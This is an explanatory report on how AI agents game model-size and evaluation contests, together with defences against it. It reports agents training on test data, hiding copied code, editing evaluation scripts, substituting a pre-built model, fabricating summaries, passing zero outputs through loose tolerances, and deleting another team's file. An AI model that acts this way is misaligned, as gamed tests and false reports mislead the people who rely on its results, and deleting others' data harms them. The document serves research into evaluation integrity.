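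The record has continued to fall. In October 2026, an AI agent that Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes designed an adder with five parameters. It took eight minutes, cost $1.05 and got all 10,010 test sums right with each of three random seeds. It also uses a position signal that repeats every 11 places. Ganesan gives the previous record as "6 (disputed), 10 strict", so there was no agreement on the count even for the best entry. (In the agent's next session, it gamed the parameter counter, a kind of behaviour that the next section covers.)

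A network with five parameters is therefore not clearly simpler than one with six. But the drop from 6,080 to 62 parameters among trained networks is too large for counting rules alone to explain, and it reflects real progress in design and training.

### Counting bytes instead

An organiser can avoid many of these arguments by measuring the size of everything in the entry, as the organisers of the 2020 EfficientQA contest did for programs that answer factual questions. Google Research's *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering* describes a track for the smallest system with at least 25% accuracy, and tracks for the most accurate system under 500 megabytes, under 6 gigabytes and at any size.

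Entrants in the EfficientQA contest could store knowledge in a network's parameters, a database or plain text. According to *Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*, every system had to contain all the knowledge it needed, and its size included the code and stored text as well as the parameters. A system therefore couldn't look up facts elsewhere while it ran, and facts moved from the network into a file still counted toward its size.

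A 25% floor easily excludes a system that gives the same answer to every question, because the questions have so many different answers. It is still a low standard, since the best system on EfficientQA's unrestricted leaderboard had 54.00% accuracy, more than twice the floor. If the smallest systems in the 25% track only just met the cutoff, as MicroNet's entries did, they would have been wrong about three times out of four. Such systems may be fine for studying how little storage a system needs, but few people would want to use them.

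The tracks with a size limit instead reward using most of the allowed space. Two systems from Facebook's research group on the same leaderboard took up 5.85 and 5.66 gibibytes, close to the limit of 6, and had 53.33% and 52.78% accuracy. The larger was 0.67 percentage points behind the best system of any size.

### Parameter Golf, where size is fixed

OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest ranked entries by how well they predicted text. The trained weights and the training code together could take up at most 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The score was the average number of bits a model needed to encode each byte of a fixed sample of web text, so lower was better.

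An entry gained nothing from being smaller than 16 megabytes, so entrants who saved space used it to build a better model. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses more than 2,000 submissions and describes how storing weights in 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 megabytes, which entrants used to widen the network and increase its layers from 9 to 11. In MicroNet, teams had used the same kind of saving to improve their rank directly.

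The best verified score fell 13.6% in about six weeks, from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. This is not directly comparable with the improvements of up to 450 times in MicroNet, because the two figures measure different things. Lee and colleagues found that near the limit of what a small network can do, a slight loss of accuracy can allow a large cut in size. MicroNet's comparison network was also not designed to be small, which made large cuts easier.

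With the size fixed, entrants shifted some of their effort to how they tested their models. The original test program split the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had almost no earlier text to use at the start of each block, and an average of 512 tokens overall. Entrants switched to overlapping blocks, which gave the model about 960 earlier tokens for each prediction that counted toward the score.

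This lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the improvement over the whole contest, without changing the model. It required 16 times as much computing during the test. The gain is real for anyone who can do the extra computing, but it doesn't mean that the 16 megabytes of weights contained any more knowledge.

Other entrants let the model keep learning during the test. In the version that OpenAI accepted, the model was scored on its predictions for a section of text before it used that section to adjust its weights. The weights were reset for each new document. The model never saw an answer before predicting it, so this isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, but the adjusted weights held information that wasn't in the original 16 megabytes.

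OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes such methods as valid but close to the boundary between improving a model and improving its evaluation, and says they need careful review. OpenAI also lists "rule-bending" among the things that impressed it about the entries. Entrants could use training data during the test only if it fit within the 16 megabytes, with no exceptions, according to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of answers for entrants.

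Some submissions appear to have broken the rules outright. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that 48 of the 1,478 submissions with a usable score, about 3%, scored below 0.9 bits per byte, far better than any verified result. They left these out of their analysis because they suspected that the models had learned from the test text. None of these scores reached the verified leaderboard, where OpenAI reproduced every entry.

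Most entrants used AI coding agents, which made copying quick. OpenAI reports that when a submission broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. At times, hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, too many to check by hand, so OpenAI built an AI agent to pick out those that needed a human reviewer.

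## When AI agents run the search and can reach the test

A conventional search can change only the model, not the program that measures its error and counts its parameters. An AI agent that writes the training code may also be able to change the data, the test or the way parameters are counted. An error cutoff then applies to the reported error, even if those changes have made it inaccurate.

Tampering with the test can do more damage than a lucky validation result. A network that passes the cutoff by luck usually has a true error only slightly above it, but an agent that rewrites the measuring code can report an error of zero for any model, no matter how many validation examples there are. If every model appears perfect, the search ranks them by size alone and selects the trivial model.

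### Ways to pass without a working model

The simplest way to game the search is to train on the validation data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to train a small language model for a given test. The rules forbade training on the test questions, editing the evaluation code or submitting a different model. An agent running MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming questions into its training script and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

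A reward for small size discourages memorising test answers a little, because the stored answers take up space. If the inputs don't help predict the answers, storing 1,000 answers from ten equally common classes takes about 3,300 bits, or 104 parameters of 32 bits each. But an agent can also write the answers into the program that runs the network, and a parameter count would not include them.

An agent can also copy from a reference model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes how agents gamed a task that asked them to speed up a training script without changing its result. A script can meet both demands by copying the finished model that the test uses for comparison instead of training one. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested five models on four scenarios, one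 of them adapted from a METR task. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scenarios by far the most, often after being told not to.

Copying can also happen because of a bug. KernelBench is a standard set of problems in which a language model writes a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. *Kevin* (2025) reports that its test ran the reference kernel first and then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already in memory.

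An agent can also write code that recognises the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that models frequently wrote shortcuts for specific test values instead of general programs. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes how Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels with language models, produced kernels that exploited loopholes in the benchmark, for example by storing the outputs for specific inputs. These kernels appeared 50 to 120 times faster than the originals. After correction, the average speedup over 200 tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

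The agent can also edit the evaluation code. In early trials of PostTrainBench, a Codex agent did this to raise its score.

### An output of zeros that passes

A badly designed test can accept a useless result even if nobody tampers with it. KernelBench accepts a kernel if its output is close enough to the reference output. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) used a number format for which the tolerance is 0.01. On 4 of the first 60 problems, every correct output is smaller than that, so an output of all zeros passes.

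One of these problems asks for a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average fraction is about 0.0000025. An output of all zeros is wrong by that amount on average, which is about 4,000 times less than the tolerance. Setting the tolerance this high is the same mistake as setting an error cutoff above the trivial baseline.

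Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments passed this way. The first divided each row into 384 blocks and applied the softmax to each separately, so the row added up to 384 instead of 1. It counted as 1.741 times faster than the baseline, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. The second wrote only 0.3% of its output and counted as 283 times faster. They investigated it only because that speed is physically impossible for this operation. The benchmark's check for cheating missed both because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none.

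Nobody had trained the models on this benchmark's score or run a search that selected for it. A search that tried thousands of kernels and kept the fastest would be much more likely to end with one like these.

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} < 0.02,$$

where $y$ is the correct output and $\hat{y}$ is the kernel's. For an output of zeros this ratio is always 1, so zeros fail however small the correct numbers are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether it has known properties, such as rows that add up to 1. In a model search, dividing a model's error by the trivial baseline has a similar effect, because the best constant answer then always scores 1.

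### Agents that build models against a fixed test

The published experiment closest to an agent-run model search is *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had no permission to edit the test. Seven agents were each given tables of data and a script to improve. They could try as many models as time allowed, and a fixed program scored each model on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final model on a hidden test set.

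Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that worked only on the public test set. In the first, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device, and the number to predict was

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

A model can learn the first term from the features $x$. The second, $b_e$, is specific to the source and unrelated to the features, so a model can get it only by looking up other rows from that source. The public test set had the same sources as the training data, while the hidden set had new ones. In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no model could have an expected accuracy above 50% without cheating.

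Two language models judged the runs, and on average they classed 57.1% as gaming. The rate was 82.5% for the shared sources, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. On the first two tasks, gamed models had a much higher error on the hidden set than on the public one, with a median difference of 1.005. For the other models it was 0.012. (The judges saw the hidden scores, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

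The 57.1% doesn't measure deliberate cheating, because it includes models that came to rely on a shortcut through ordinary optimisation, and because the instructions in half of the runs didn't warn against looking up a source. However, among the runs that both judges classed as gaming, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues also ran small preliminary trials with autoresearch, an open-source program in which an agent improves a language model's training script by the keep-or-revert cycle described earlier. This setup is much closer to a real model search. They found no clear cheating by any of the agents they tried. Telling an agent that funding depended on the results, or setting it an unattainable target, made no difference. They suggest that the strict procedure helped, and that the agents always had other legitimate changes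 to try.

None of these experiments rewarded small size. A size-weighted search might increase the incentive to cheat, because the agent has to meet the error cutoff with ever smaller networks and will eventually be unable to do so without cheating.

### How often agents cheat on other tasks

Before language-model agents became common, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, earning a higher measured reward while doing worse at the real goal.

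The May 2026 suite by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tests language models in eight environments. In two of them, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. A correct program fails that test, so passing every test counts as gaming. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of each answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary.

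Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the environments. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% after this training. It roughly quadrupled on coding tasks, the kind of work an agent does in a model search, and rose by 43% on the others. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found much more gaming in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way, than in DeepSeek-V3.

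Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table combines rates from these two pages with those for Claude and Grok in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

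| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover cheating on tasks in general, not specifically in size-weighted model search. Some of the cheating doesn't involve a score. For example, one agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

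Some of the most capable models are among those that cheat least, so greater ability doesn't have to mean more gaming. The results from PostTrainBench are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score with no flags.

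Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a search, because the search selects the candidate with the highest score. Suppose an agent proposes 200 candidates and each has an independent 0.8% chance of containing a successful cheat. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.992^{200}$, or about 80%. The search would select a cheating candidate that reports zero error and a tiny size. The real rate per candidate could be much higher or lower than 0.8%.

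### Telling the agent not to cheat

Telling agents not to game the test helps, but not reliably. For half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against shortcuts such as duplicated rows and shared sources. The rate of gaming was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no difference.

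Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got better results from instructions that named the exact exploit. These almost eliminated gaming in one environment but reduced it much less in the coding tasks. A designer who knew every exploit in advance could write such instructions, but could also fix the test instead.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail may be more useful. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any article they couldn't summarise, the rate of made-up summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The same option worked less well in the coding tasks. In a model search, the designer could tell the agent that "no network meets the cutoff" is a valid result.

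### A separate evaluator

A stronger defence is to score models with a program that the agent can't edit. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 images and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They first ran scripted attacks that tried to change the evaluation code and to read the test data during training. Under each form of protection, every attack of a given kind had the same outcome.

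| Protection | Changing the evaluation code | Reading test data during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Scoring with a separate, trusted copy | Failed | Succeeded |
| Blocking test data during training | Succeeded | Failed |
| Both | Failed | Failed |

They then told agents only to improve the score. The agents tried to change the evaluation in about half of the runs, and none tried to read the test data. Scoring with the trusted copy eliminated successful tampering but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

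These agents used TinyLlama and Qwen, so the 50% rate is weak evidence of how often the latest agents would tamper. Atinafu and Cohen also did not test attacks on the operating system. A more capable agent might look for a way around the protection, so the evaluator should run on a separate machine if possible.

A separate evaluator doesn't fix a weak test. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that a run can stay within every boundary and still exploit a poor criterion for success. The shortcuts in Prasad and colleagues' experiment worked without any change to the evaluator.

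### Hidden test data

Hidden test data can expose these shortcuts only if the shortcuts fail on it. Prasad and colleagues' hidden set contained new sources and no near-copies. If they had held out random rows of the original data instead, looking up the source would have worked there too, and the gamed models would have passed. The designer therefore has to split the data by whatever will be new in use, such as patients, devices or dates.

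The agent should also learn as little as possible from the hidden test. *KernelBench-Verified* warns that a model that finds out which hidden tests it failed could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A designer can avoid this by testing only the finalists and not telling the agent the results.

### Measuring the delivered file

The evaluator should measure the model's size instead of accepting the agent's count. It can load the delivered files on a clean machine with no access to the training data, the reference model or the internet, and run the hidden test on the same files it measured. Any stored answers then have to be inside those files, where they count toward the measured size.

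Counting bytes, including those in code, can detect stored information that a parameter count misses. The 1,000 memorised answers from the earlier example would add at least 415 bytes wherever the agent put them. A model that looks up the source of each row would have to include a table with an entry for each source, which would also add to the count. EfficientQA and Parameter Golf used byte counts, but neither contest tested how well they work against an agent that is trying to evade them.

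A size check can't show where a model came from. In PostTrainBench, an agent running Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and submitted the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B instead. A file of the expected size would not have aroused suspicion, but the script's description revealed the substitution.

### Reviewing the winning code

Someone should therefore read the winning code before anyone uses the model. Rank and colleagues had a language model check every run's code and data, and gave flagged runs the score of the untrained base model. The checker flagged the use of test data 23 times across one group of agents. They caution that it may have missed violations or flagged runs that had none.

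Government testers use similar methods. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, used a language model to search its records of agent tests and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the grader. UK AISI, its British counterpart, checked its automated monitor against cases of cheating that people had identified. It treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

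Only a few candidates from a model search matter in the end, so a person has time to check them carefully. But if no one checks until the end, the agent may have spent most of the search building on an early cheat. It makes sense to review each candidate that sets a new record when it appears, starting with any whose results seem implausibly good.

The designer also has to decide what to do with a cheat after rejecting it. OpenAI saw agents in the Parameter Golf contest copy rule-breaking entries. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reproduced this kind of copying in experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the one they saw.

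The effect carried over to new problems. With no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A designer should delete rejected cheats from the earlier results the agent sees, because marking them as failures may not stop it from trying them again.
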